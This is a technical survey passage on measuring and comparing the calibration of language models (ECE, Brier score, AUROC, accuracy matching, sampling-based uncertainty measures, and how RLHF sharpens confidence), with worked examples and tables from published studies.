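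Reporting accuracy next to ECE helps, but a constant confidence like Model A's can still look best. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, took an image classifier that was right 85.14% of the time and replaced all its confidence scores with a single number, its accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. ECE on the test images fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, far below the 2.59% that a standard recalibration method achieved. Accuracy stayed the same, so a table showing only accuracy and ECE would have made the constant look like the best method. The Brier score, computed over all the image classes, worsened from 0.227 to 0.275.

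### Matching accuracy before comparing

Yang and colleagues propose three ways to put two models on an equal footing before comparing their calibration.

*Matched proportions* reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy equals the other's. If the accuracies are *a*_A and the lower *a*_B, the weights are

$$w = \begin{cases} a_B / a_A & \text{for a right answer} \\ (1-a_B)/(1-a_A) & \text{for a wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

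Matching the 60% model's accuracy means giving each right answer from the 80% model a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. Out of 100 answers, the 80 right ones then count as 60 and the 20 wrong ones as 40. Weighted accuracy is 0.6, confidence is still 0.9, and the ECE is 0.3, the same as for the 60% model. The two models' Brier scores are also equal.

*Shared outcomes* keeps only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong. If the 80% model gets right every question that the 60% model does, then out of 100 questions, both models get 60 right, both get 20 wrong, and the other 20 are excluded. Each model is right on 75% of the remaining questions and has an ECE of 0.15.

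*Shared candidates* pools the two models' answers to each question and has both models rate every answer in the pool, so that neither gets an easier set to judge.

The tests covered eight pairs of open models. Three pairs compared a small model with a large one (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS), and five compared the same model with more and less reasoning (three sizes of Qwen3 and two of GPT-OSS). The questions came from TriviaQA, the science subjects of MMLU-Pro, the factual set FreshQA, the graduate-level science set GPQA Diamond and the reasoning part of LiveBench. The confidence scores were verbalized confidence, P(True) and agreement among ten samples.

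Across the 40 combinations of model pair and question set, the accuracy gap and the raw ECE gap had a correlation of −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45), so a bigger lead in accuracy tended to come with a bigger advantage in ECE. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the 40 points share models and questions.

Verbalized confidence on TriviaQA shows what matching can do. Each cell gives the small model's ECE and then the large model's, in percent.

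| Pair | Accuracy | Raw | Matched proportions | Shared outcomes | Shared candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 59.9 / 79.1 | 29.9 / 18.9 | 29.9 / 29.5 | 18.3 / 18.3 | 23.6 / 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 41.4 / 71.7 | 32.8 / 20.6 | 32.8 / 40.0 | 27.0 / 27.6 | 28.4 / 18.6 |

The large Llama model's 11-point advantage nearly disappears in two of the three views. In the same two views, the large Qwen2.5 model falls behind the smaller one, though in one of them the difference is too small to matter. In the third view, which uses shared candidates, both large models stay ahead.

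Reversals like this occurred in 265 of 720 comparisons. For ECE, at least one of the three views reversed the raw ranking in 71.7% of the 120 combinations of pair, question set and confidence score. That figure is high partly because it counts even a small reversal in a single view. When Yang and colleagues required the raw and matched gaps to be clearly different from zero and in opposite directions, the share was 25.8% for ECE and 37.5% for the Brier score. Reversals were much more common when the accuracy gap exceeded ten points, but they did not increase steadily as the gap widened further.

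A few of the published figures don't fit the method, which makes the exact counts somewhat uncertain but doesn't affect the general pattern. The high-effort GPT-OSS models have the same reweighted scores when compared with each other as when compared with their low-effort versions, although the two comparisons require different target accuracies. On FreshQA, reweighting changes the verbalized ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 50.7% to 47.2%, even though it is the less accurate model in the comparison and its score should stay the same.

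### What matching gets wrong

Suppose one model assigns 0.8 confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time, while another assigns 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting the first model's answers to bring its accuracy down to 60% raises its ECE from 0 to 0.2, so it looks worse than the second model only because its confidence matched its original, higher accuracy. Reweighting assumes that a model's confidence on right answers, and on wrong ones, would stay the same if it were right less often, but a well-calibrated model would assign lower confidence.

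*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch et al., 2015) explains that a proper scoring rule stops being proper when its weights depend on the outcome, because the best report is then the true probability distorted by the weights. For example, if correct answers have a weight of 0.75 and wrong answers a weight of 2, a model with a true 80% chance of being right gets its best expected score by stating 60%. Scoring only cases with certain outcomes has a similar effect. One simulation in the paper compared a forecaster that had the best available information with one that added 2.5 to the same forecasts. Over all cases, the first had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the second 6.96. On the largest 5% of observations, the biased forecaster did better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12. Grouping cases by the forecast, as a reliability diagram does, avoids the problem.

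Restricting the comparison to shared outcomes also changes which questions count. Yang and colleagues kept a median of 78% of the questions, and only 55.2% for Llama 3.1 on FreshQA. The excluded questions are those on which the two models' outcomes differ, and someone considering switching models would particularly want to know how confidence behaves on those questions.

Matched figures still help to test claims that larger models, or models that reason more, are better at judging their own answers. If a claimed advantage disappears under matching, the claim needs better evidence. But someone deploying one model needs its raw figures. A user who reads 0.9 as a probability is wrong by 10 percentage points with the 80% model and by 30 with the 60% model, and that difference matters to the user whatever its cause. Yang and colleagues leave open whether their matched rankings predict anything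 about abstention.

AUROC avoids the mechanical part of the problem, because it does not depend on the proportion of right answers. The weights of 0.75 and 2 would leave it unchanged. (It can still rise with accuracy for other reasons.)

Psychologists face the same difficulty when comparing people, and they often use the M-ratio. This divides a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by a measure of skill at the task. A value of 1 means that the confidence uses all the information behind the answers. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes the ratio's use on language models. However, the ratio requires a task with two alternatives, which open-ended questions don't provide. The revised version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) abandons the M-ratio for this reason, explaining that it is close to 1 by construction on such questions. *Measuring (some aspects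 of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) still favors the approach where it applies, but notes recent challenges to the idea that the ratio is independent of skill.

### The hard-easy effect

A model's raw ECE also depends on the questions used to measure it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with a preregistered analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard sets, such as logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Almost every model was underconfident on the easy sets, which were school science (SciQ) and SAT reading questions.

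In people, this pattern is called the hard-easy effect, and its simplest explanation is statistical. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so when questions get harder, confidence drops less than accuracy does.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | SciQ | 95.4% | 94.7% | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | LSAT logic | 38.4% | 89.5% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LSAT logic | 96.5% | 97.5% | 0.04 |
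| Llama 3.1 8B | SAT reading | 83.8% | 85.5% | 0.12 |
| o3 | SAT reading | 97.7% | 75.6% | 0.22 |

Between SciQ and the LSAT questions, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell by 57 points but its stated confidence fell by only 5, so its ECE went from very low to very high. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated even higher confidence on the LSAT questions, but its ECE was 0.04 because it got all but three of the 86 questions right. Three mistakes are too few to tell whether it can recognize its mistakes. On the SAT questions, high accuracy had the opposite effect on the ECE of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model was underconfident, so its high accuracy widened the gap between accuracy and confidence, leaving it with a worse ECE than a small Llama model that made many more errors.

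Other evidence suggests that confidence is only loosely related to difficulty. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured the difficulty of competition mathematics problems by the share of other models that failed them. Difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.53 to 0.56 with how much a model's answer changed when the problem was reworded, but only about 0.25 with the model's average uncertainty over the next token. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave language models a graduate economics exam and found that they could identify the hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest were barely related to their success.

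### LifeEval

SciQ and the LSAT differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives the model an American's sex and current age. The model predicts the age at death and gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US Social Security life tables supply the actual probability for each prediction. Even the best possible predictions would fall within the specified range only 56.8% of the time on average.

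The models' guesses had a 9.6% chance of being within one year of the correct answer, but their stated confidence was 34.2%. With a margin of 20 years, the chance was 92.0% and their stated confidence was 80.5%. The hard-easy effect therefore appears even when the task stays the same.

LifeEval also comes close to a comparison without the accuracy confound.

| | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
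|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

By the formula for overconfident models, the 1.4-point difference in accuracy could explain roughly 0.014 of the 0.113 gap in ECE. Most of the rest comes from how the models' confidence changes with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 stated almost the same confidence however hard the question was, while DeepSeek-R1's confidence closely followed its actual chance of being correct.

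Some models may have memorized the life tables, which would improve their stated probabilities without any general skill at judging answers. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning and found strong signs of specific table values in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses, 71.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 50.1% of o3's. The two Claude reasoning models and GPT-4o, the best chat model, showed almost no such signs. The Claude models had ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063, compared with 0.085 for GPT-4o, so the reasoning models still have an advantage in calibration, but a smaller one than the averages suggest. Reasoning training may help by giving a model room to find reasons for doubt, but the two groups also differ in size, age and developer, so it is only one possible cause.

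### Reading a table that compares families

- Look at accuracy before ECE. If two models are more than about ten points apart, their ECE ranking is weak evidence about which one judges its own answers better.
- Subtract accuracy from mean confidence. ECE is the same for a model that is 10 points too confident and one that is 10 points too cautious, and only the overconfident one exposes users to more errors than they expect.
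- Find a measure of error ranking, such as AUROC, to set beside the ECE.
- Count the wrong answers. A model with three errors has an AUROC that one more error could change completely.
- Check that every model got the same questions and the same kind of confidence score, and find out what happened to unusable responses. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that all models answered in a readable format, which cut the LSAT set from 230 to 86.
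- Treat small differences in ECE as noise unless the table comes with intervals. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) warns that biased estimates may have affected the conclusions of well-known earlier studies.
- Ask whether the confidence was meant for one answer or for the question. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, separate the two. If a model gets a question right on 60% of its attempts, a confidence of 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.24 against a single attempt and zero against the long-run rate.
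- To choose a model for deployment, use raw figures from questions like the ones it will face. Matched figures are for claims that one family is better than another at judging its own answers.

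## OPT, LLaMA, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions

In 2023 Lin and colleagues tested four model families under one protocol, with the same questions and the same grader: Meta's OPT, LLaMA and Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The study appeared in a journal in 2024, and its models are now several generations old. It is still a good test case because the models differed widely in accuracy under the same conditions, and raw comparisons mislead most when accuracy differs widely.

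### The protocol

The questions came from TriviaQA (9,960 questions), Natural Questions (3,610) and CoQA (7,983). The study's code page, *uq nlg*, lists the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and OPT and the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It does not list Llama 2, so it doesn't show whether the study used the base or chat version, which can behave differently. According to the page, GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance later "dropped a lot", so anyone who repeats the experiment under the same model name may be testing a different model.

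For each question, Lin and colleagues

1. sampled 20 answers from the model;
2. ran an entailment model, DeBERTa, on every ordered pair of answers to get the probability that the first entails the second;
3. averaged the two directions, which gives one similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair;
4. turned the 20-by-20 table of similarities into a confidence score;
5. ranked the answers by that score and computed AUARC from the grades.

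They also tried two other similarity measures in place of entailment: word overlap, and one minus the probability that the answers contradict each other. The method needs only text from the model under test.

GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers, and its grades agreed with people's roughly 95% of the time, as described earlier. The answers it graded included those of GPT-3.5, a model from its own family, and it may have shared some of that model's misconceptions.

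### From similarities to a score

Instead of sorting answers into groups, as semantic entropy does, Lin and colleagues kept the similarities as they were and treated the answers as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar answers. Call the similarity of answers *i* and *j* *w*ᵢⱼ, and let *m* be the number of answers. The *degree* of answer *j* is its total similarity to all the answers, including itself:

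$$D_j = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_{ij}$$

Dividing by *m* gives a confidence score for that answer. Averaging over the answers and subtracting from 1 gives an uncertainty score for the question:

$$C_{\mathrm{deg}}(j) = \frac{D_j}{m}, \qquad U_{\mathrm{deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j=1}^{m} D_j$$

The other two measures use the graph Laplacian, a matrix that mathematicians use to find clusters in networks. With *W* as the table of similarities and *D* as the matrix that has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere,

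$$L = I - D^{-1/2}\, W\, D^{-1/2}$$

If the answers form *g* separate groups, with full similarity inside each group and none between groups, then *g* of the eigenvalues of *L* are 0 and the rest are 1. The *eigenvalue* measure extends this count to similarities between 0 and 1:

$$U_{\mathrm{eig}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

It can be read as the number of different meanings among the answers, with fractions allowed.

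*Eccentricity* uses the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues to give each answer a position in space, with one coordinate per eigenvector. Similar answers get nearby positions. An answer's confidence is the negative of its distance from the average position. The question's uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared distances.

Suppose a model gives three answers to the question of when the Titanic sank: "1912", "April 1912" and "1915". "April 1912" entails "1912" with probability 0.98, say. The reverse probability is lower, 0.82, because "1912" leaves out the month. The average is 0.9. If each of these answers has a similarity of 0.1 to "1915", then

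$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.9 & 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The degrees are the row sums, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.2. Dividing by three gives confidence scores of 0.67 for each of the first two answers and 0.40 for "1915". The degrees add up to 5.2, so the question's uncertainty is 1 − 5.2/9 = 0.42.

The eigenvalues of *L* are 0, 0.217 and 0.95, so the eigenvalue measure is 1 + 0.783 + 0.05 = 1.83. When no eigenvalue is above 1 and every answer has a similarity of 1 to itself, the measure equals the sum of the reciprocals of the degrees, here 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1.2, which is a quicker way to check it by hand.

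Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors of the two smaller eigenvalues as coordinates for the answers. "1912" and "April 1912" are both at (0.62, 0.34), and "1915" is at (0.48, −0.88). The first two are 0.41 from the average position and "1915" is 0.82 from it, so "1915" again gets the lowest confidence.

| Uncertainty measure | Three identical answers | The example | Three unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
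| Degree | 0 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Eccentricity | 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Eigenvalue | 1 | 1.83 | 3 |

When the answers fall into completely separate groups, the eigenvalue measure doesn't reflect the sizes of those groups. Twenty answers split 19 to 1 and twenty split 10 to 10 both score 2, although the even split indicates far more uncertainty. The degree measure gives them 0.095 and 0.5. The eigenvalue measure also rates only the question, so all 20 answers to it share one score. Like semantic entropy, all three measures fail to detect errors that the model repeats across its answers.

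### The share of the possible gain

Because AUARC's floor and ceiling both move with accuracy, a more accurate model gets a higher AUARC even with a useless score. A fairer figure is the share of the distance from the floor (a random score) to the ceiling (a perfect ranking, which Lin and colleagues call the oracle) that a score covers:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{\text{oracle} - \text{random}}$$

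The percentages below are calculated from the AUARC values that Lin and colleagues published for the eigenvalue measure with entailment similarity. Their tables cover two sets of sampling settings.

| Question set | Settings | OPT | LLaMA | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | main | 89% | 92% | 83% | 66% |
| TriviaQA | temperature 0.5 | 78% | 84% | 85% | 48% |
| CoQA | main | 77% | 79% | 63% | 51% |
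| CoQA | temperature 0.5 | 59% | 66% | 62% | 44% |
| Natural Questions | main | 65% | 70% | 58% | 45% |
| Natural Questions | temperature 0.5 | 59% | 61% | 58% | 30% |

In the main results, LLaMA yielded the largest share of the possible gain on all three question sets, followed by OPT, then LLaMA's successor Llama 2, then GPT-3.5 Turbo. Someone who had built an abstention rule on LLaMA's samples in early 2023 and then moved to GPT-3.5 Turbo would have had fewer errors to catch, but the score would have been worse at detecting them.

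In the main results, however, Lin and colleagues sampled LLaMA, OPT and GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 1, but Llama 2 at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.9, which restricts each choice to the most probable tokens that together reach 90%. The Llama 2 settings can make sampled answers agree much more often. If a model gives the right year a probability of 0.8 and a wrong year 0.2, about four of 20 samples at temperature 1 contain the wrong year. At temperature 0.6, the probabilities become 0.91 and 0.09, and the top-p rule then removes the wrong year because the right one already covers 90%. All 20 answers then agree, and the eigenvalue measure falls from 2 to 1.

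When all four models run at temperature 0.5, the gap between LLaMA and Llama 2 nearly disappears, going from 9, 16 and 12 points in the main results (in the order of the table) to −1, 4 and 3. Different settings therefore probably explain most of Llama 2's apparent decline. GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, still trails LLaMA by 22 to 36 points at temperature 0.5, compared with 25 to 28 in the main results.

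### Why GPT-3.5 Turbo might yield less

A simple case suggests that GPT-3.5 Turbo's higher accuracy does not explain its lower share of the possible gain. Suppose a score takes two values, and 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones get the higher value. The AUROC is then 0.8 at any accuracy, but on a large test the share is about 52% for a model that is right 25% of the time and about 66% for one that is right 90% of the time. Real scores are less tidy, but if they behave at all like this, higher accuracy should have raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share.

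Less varied samples are a more likely cause. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a chat model, and chat tuning may concentrate probability on one preferred reply, so that 20 samples agree even when the model has little basis for its answer. The temperature comparison is consistent with this explanation, since the shares of LLaMA and OPT fell by 6 to 18 points with less random sampling. It doesn't prove the explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo also differs from the others in its training data, probably in its size, and in which questions it still gets wrong. A model that answers most easy questions correctly may mainly fail on those where its training text was also wrong, and it would repeat those errors in every sample.

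Grading errors could also account for some of the deficit. Suppose a grader is wrong 5% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. If a model gets 300 of 1,000 answers right, the grader marks 665 real errors and 15 correct answers as wrong, so about 2% of the apparent errors are false. If the model gets 900 right, the grader marks 95 real errors and 45 correct answers as wrong, so about a third of the apparent errors are false. No confidence score should be expected to identify these false errors, but the oracle does because it is computed from the same grades. The oracle's score therefore becomes harder to reach as the model's accuracy rises. The study cannot separate this effect from the effect of uniform samples without human grades for all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's supposed errors.

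### When the model judges its own answer

Lin and colleagues also tested P(True), the probability that a model assigns to its answer being true, on the three open families. For OPT on TriviaQA, P(True) did worse than chance, with an AUARC of 20.25 against 25.75 for a random order. Averaged over all cut-offs, answers kept using P(True) were right about 20% of the time, compared with about 26% for answers kept at random. P(True) helped slightly with LLaMA and more with Llama 2, though its benefit for Llama 2 was clear only on TriviaQA.

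OPT had usable information, since its samples gave 89% of the possible gain on the same question set, but it seems to have been unable to use that information in a true-or-false question. This is plausible for a base model of its size, because Kadavath and colleagues got their good results from larger models and a carefully chosen format. An operator could in principle reverse such a score, but would need graded answers to discover that it was inverted.

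The two signals also rank the families differently. Llama 2 did no better than LLaMA when judged by samples, and did worse in some settings, but it did better when judged by P(True) on TriviaQA. Any claim that Llama 2's confidence is better at identifying its wrong answers is therefore unclear unless it specifies the signal.

### Token probabilities in related families

*LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) compared overlapping model families by calibration instead of ranking. LitCab is a small trained layer that adjusts a model's token probabilities, but the comparison used the unadjusted models. The confidence score was the length-normalized sequence probability, and GPT-4 graded the short answers. Every prompt for the five short-answer sets contained 15 worked examples.

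According to the paper's abstract, "GPT-family" models were better calibrated than LLaMA, Llama 2 and Vicuna. "GPT-family" here means GPT2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, and GPT-J, an open model that other developers released in 2021. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were used only to process and grade the answers.

In the table, "top half" is the accuracy of the half of the answers with the highest confidence. The last column averages the published results for Natural Questions, TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and WikiQA.

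| Model | Natural Questions, top half | Natural Questions, ECE | TriviaQA, top half | TriviaQA, ECE | Mean ECE, five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 1.5B | 6.2% | 0.045 | 10.0% | 0.063 | 0.054 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 14.6% | 0.059 | 27.0% | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| LLaMA, 7B | 35.8% | 0.144 | 47.4% | 0.137 | 0.127 |
| LLaMA, 13B | 40.2% | 0.123 | 56.4% | 0.133 | 0.122 |
| LLaMA, 30B | 46.6% | 0.169 | 46.2% | 0.052 | 0.116 |
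| Llama 2, 7B | 28.8% | 0.171 | 50.0% | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 44.8% | 0.139 | 45.4% | 0.087 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna, 13B | 24.6% | 0.204 | 46.4% | 0.186 | 0.209 |

GPT2-XL has the lowest average ECE by a wide margin, but it is nearly useless at answering the questions. On Natural Questions, only 6.2% of the more confident half of its answers were right. Assuming the less confident half did no better, its overall accuracy was between 3% and 6%. Assigning zero confidence to every answer gives an ECE equal to the accuracy, so doing that would have scored between 0.03 and 0.06, which makes GPT2-XL's 0.045 unimpressive. Its ECE was low because it was nearly always wrong and its token probabilities were low.

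Liu and colleagues measured the largest share of Natural Questions that each model could answer, abstaining on the rest, while staying above 50% accuracy. The share was 0.1% for GPT2-XL and 44.5% for LLaMA 30B, even though LLaMA 30B's ECE was almost four times as high. Liu and colleagues mention GPT2-XL's low accuracy and conclude that developers should improve accuracy and calibration together. The table supports a stronger conclusion, that ECE should not be used to choose between models this far apart in accuracy.

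The Vicuna result is more convincing. Vicuna is LLaMA 13B trained further on conversations shared by users, so this comparison changes much less than one between families. Vicuna's ECE was worse than LLaMA 13B's on seven of the eight tasks, including three with longer answers. On the three sets with the shortest answers, Vicuna's top half was also less accurate, which could explain some of the worse calibration there. Lower accuracy can't easily explain the other four cases. On TruthfulQA, for example, 55.2% of Vicuna's top half was right, against 36.2% for LLaMA, yet Vicuna's ECE was 0.200 against 0.121.

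Liu and colleagues also report that larger models in a family are better calibrated on short answers. This is true on average, with exceptions such as LLaMA 30B, which had the worst ECE of the three LLaMA sizes on Natural Questions but the best on TriviaQA. Size was not the only difference, because LLaMA 30B also ran in a compressed, lower-precision form that was unnecessary for the smaller models.

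Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, give cleaner evidence on size. They used Pythia, a suite of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. On MMLU, every Pythia model was only slightly better than guessing, but ECE fell steadily as size increased. Accuracy barely changed, so ECE fell because the larger models' confidence was lower and closer to their poor accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on other families, calibration improved steadily with size in OPT and Llama 2, but LLaMA again had outliers.

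None of these calibration results reproduces a decline from LLaMA to Llama 2. In Liu and colleagues' averages, Llama 2 does slightly better at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. Both studies could be right, since calibration and error ranking are different properties. But the result fits the suspicion that Lin and colleagues' sampling settings, rather than the model itself, lowered Llama 2's scores.

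### OPT and GPT-3 across other tasks

A model family's calibration on trivia may be a poor guide to its calibration on other tasks. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models under standard conditions, with five worked examples in each prompt. The models included OPT with 175 billion weights and several versions of GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-3.5. Among the GPT-3 versions were the original model, davinci, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions.

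The relation between accuracy and calibration varied by task. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. The mechanical advantage of accurate models therefore does not always decide the calibration ranking. One possible reason is that the more accurate models were underconfident on HellaSwag, as o3 was on the SAT questions.

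OPT's calibration varied widely between tasks. When judging whether film reviews were positive, OPT was right about 95% of the time and was among the accurate models that Liang and colleagues describe as fairly well calibrated, with two exceptions, neither of which was OPT. When identifying toxic comments, also a two-option task, OPT was right 50.2% of the time, which is about chance. Every model had an ECE of at least 0.40 on this task, including the tuned text-davinci-002, which was the most accurate at 66.8%. If OPT's error was mostly overconfidence, its average confidence was about 90%.

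GPT-J's calibration on short-answer questions was also a poor guide to its calibration on text classification. Liu and colleagues counted it among the better calibrated models, with an ECE between 0.045 and 0.133 on their short-answer sets. On HELM's mixed set of text classification tasks, its accuracy was among the best, at 78% or higher, but its ECE was 0.457.

*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) varied the number of worked examples in GPT-3's prompt and found that accuracy was 5.8 points lower with two examples than with 64, but calibration was better. Most of the calibration error came from overconfidence. GPT-3's confidence scores were still useful for abstention, because its most confident answers were much more accurate than the rest. The scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better than those of an older question-answering system trained for the purpose.

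### Later tests on newer models

The finding with the most support from later work is that models tuned for conversation tend to be overconfident. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports notable overconfidence in four open models, including Vicuna, after training on human preferences. This agrees with Liu and colleagues, although only their comparison with LLaMA isolates the effect of the extra training.

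Token probabilities from the next generation of closed models showed the same clumping that limits stated percentages. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o Mini on 45.7%. After recalibration on graded answers, GPT-4o's ECE was at most 4.8% on every question set. Rejecting answers whose recalibrated confidence fell below a chosen level also reduced the error rate to roughly the intended level. Abstention worked much better here than GPT-3.5 Turbo's samples would suggest, but this method requires logprobs, which many newer closed models don't return.

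Zhao and colleagues got nearly identical tool calls from a closed model, which indirectly supports the idea that newer models give less varied samples. They studied agents rather than trivia questions, so the result shows that the mechanism exists but doesn't confirm that it explains GPT-3.5 Turbo's deficit in 2023.

GPT2-XL has low ECE but little practical use, an extreme case of the mismatch between calibration and error ranking that Tao and colleagues found in a survey that included Llama 3, Llama 4, GPT-4.1 and o3. The order of the four families in Lin and colleagues' experiment lacks similar support, because the later studies use other signals and other questions. Even in the original experiment, the order changes with the sampling temperature.

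## How chat and reasoning training change confidence

Developers make a chat model by training a base model on examples of good answers, which is called instruction tuning, and usually also on rewards that reflect what people prefer. Reasoning models get further rewards for solving problems whose answers a program can check. Vicuna was less well calibrated than its base model, LLaMA, which suggests that something in this later training distorts confidence. A likely explanation is that base training, unlike reward training, favors accurate probabilities.

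### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Base training minimizes log loss. For each token of the training text, the loss is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to that token. Suppose a certain context continues with A in 70% of texts and with B in the other 30%. A model that gives A a probability of *q* has an expected loss of

$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

This is 0.69 at *q* = 0.5, 0.61 at 0.7 and 0.85 at 0.93, and it is lowest at 0.7. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

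Training text includes exam questions followed by their answers, so the same pressure acts on answer letters. If a model gave 0.7 to its chosen answer on a group of two-option questions but was right on only 60% of them, lowering those probabilities to 0.6 would reduce its loss by about 0.02 per question. But log loss rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true, so giving a popular misconception a high probability can also reduce the loss.

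### How rewards sharpen probabilities

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward *r*(*y*) estimates how much people would like answer *y*. Training raises the average reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If π₀ is the original distribution over answers, π the new one and *β* the strength of the penalty, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

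The best possible π multiplies each original probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rewrite the objective in terms of π*. It becomes

$$\beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The sum is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative that does not train a separate reward model, is designed to reach the same optimum.

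Nothing in the formula ties an answer's new probability to its chance of being right. Suppose a base model gives two answers honest probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected rewards are then 0.7 and 0.3. With *β* at about 0.24, the exponential multiplies the odds of the first answer by 5.4, and its probability rises to 0.93. Cubing the original probabilities and renormalizing them has the same effect:

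$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} = \frac{0.343}{0.370} \approx 0.93$$

The first answer is still right 70% of the time, so the model is now overconfident by 23 points. Its average reward is higher, though, because it gives the more accurate answer more often. A model that samples the two answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 is right 58% of the time, while one that always gives the first answer is right 70% of the time. A weaker penalty moves the first answer's probability even closer to 1. Actual training stops short of the optimum and uses imperfect rewards, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

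Sharpening can worsen error ranking as well as calibration. Suppose a model gives the two options on one question probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and on another question gives one option 0.58 and three others 0.14 each. The first question has the higher confidence. If the probabilities are cubed and rescaled to sum to 1, the confidences become 0.77 and 0.96, so the second question now has the higher confidence.

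### Temperature scaling

The usual repair is to divide the model's raw scores by a constant. If *z*ᵢ is the raw score (logit) of option *i*, the rescaled probability is

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and renormalizes. A temperature of *T* = 3 therefore undoes cubing, turning 0.93 and 0.07 back into 0.7 and 0.3. It also restores the order of the two questions in the last example. An operator finds *T* by minimizing log loss on questions with known answers. The most probable option stays the same at every temperature, so accuracy does not change.

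A single temperature can restore the original probabilities only if training sharpened every question by the same power. Even the simple reward above doesn't quite do this. With the same *β*, it raises an original probability of 0.9 to 0.996, and *T* = 3 lowers that to 0.87. The mismatch grows if the reward pushes harder on some topics than on others. Temperature also can't restore the original ranking of answers if training changes it, for example when graders like a flattering wrong answer and its probability overtakes that of the right one. And if the model's probability rounds to exactly 1 on many questions, as GPT-4o's did on more than a fifth of MMLU, temperature can't recover the differences between those questions.

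Operators often lack the labelled answers needed to fit a temperature for their task. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small network on several labelled tasks to predict a suitable temperature from the model's activations. For a new task, they average the network's predictions over a set of unlabelled questions to get one temperature. A network trained for the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 also improved the calibration of the 70-billion-weight version.

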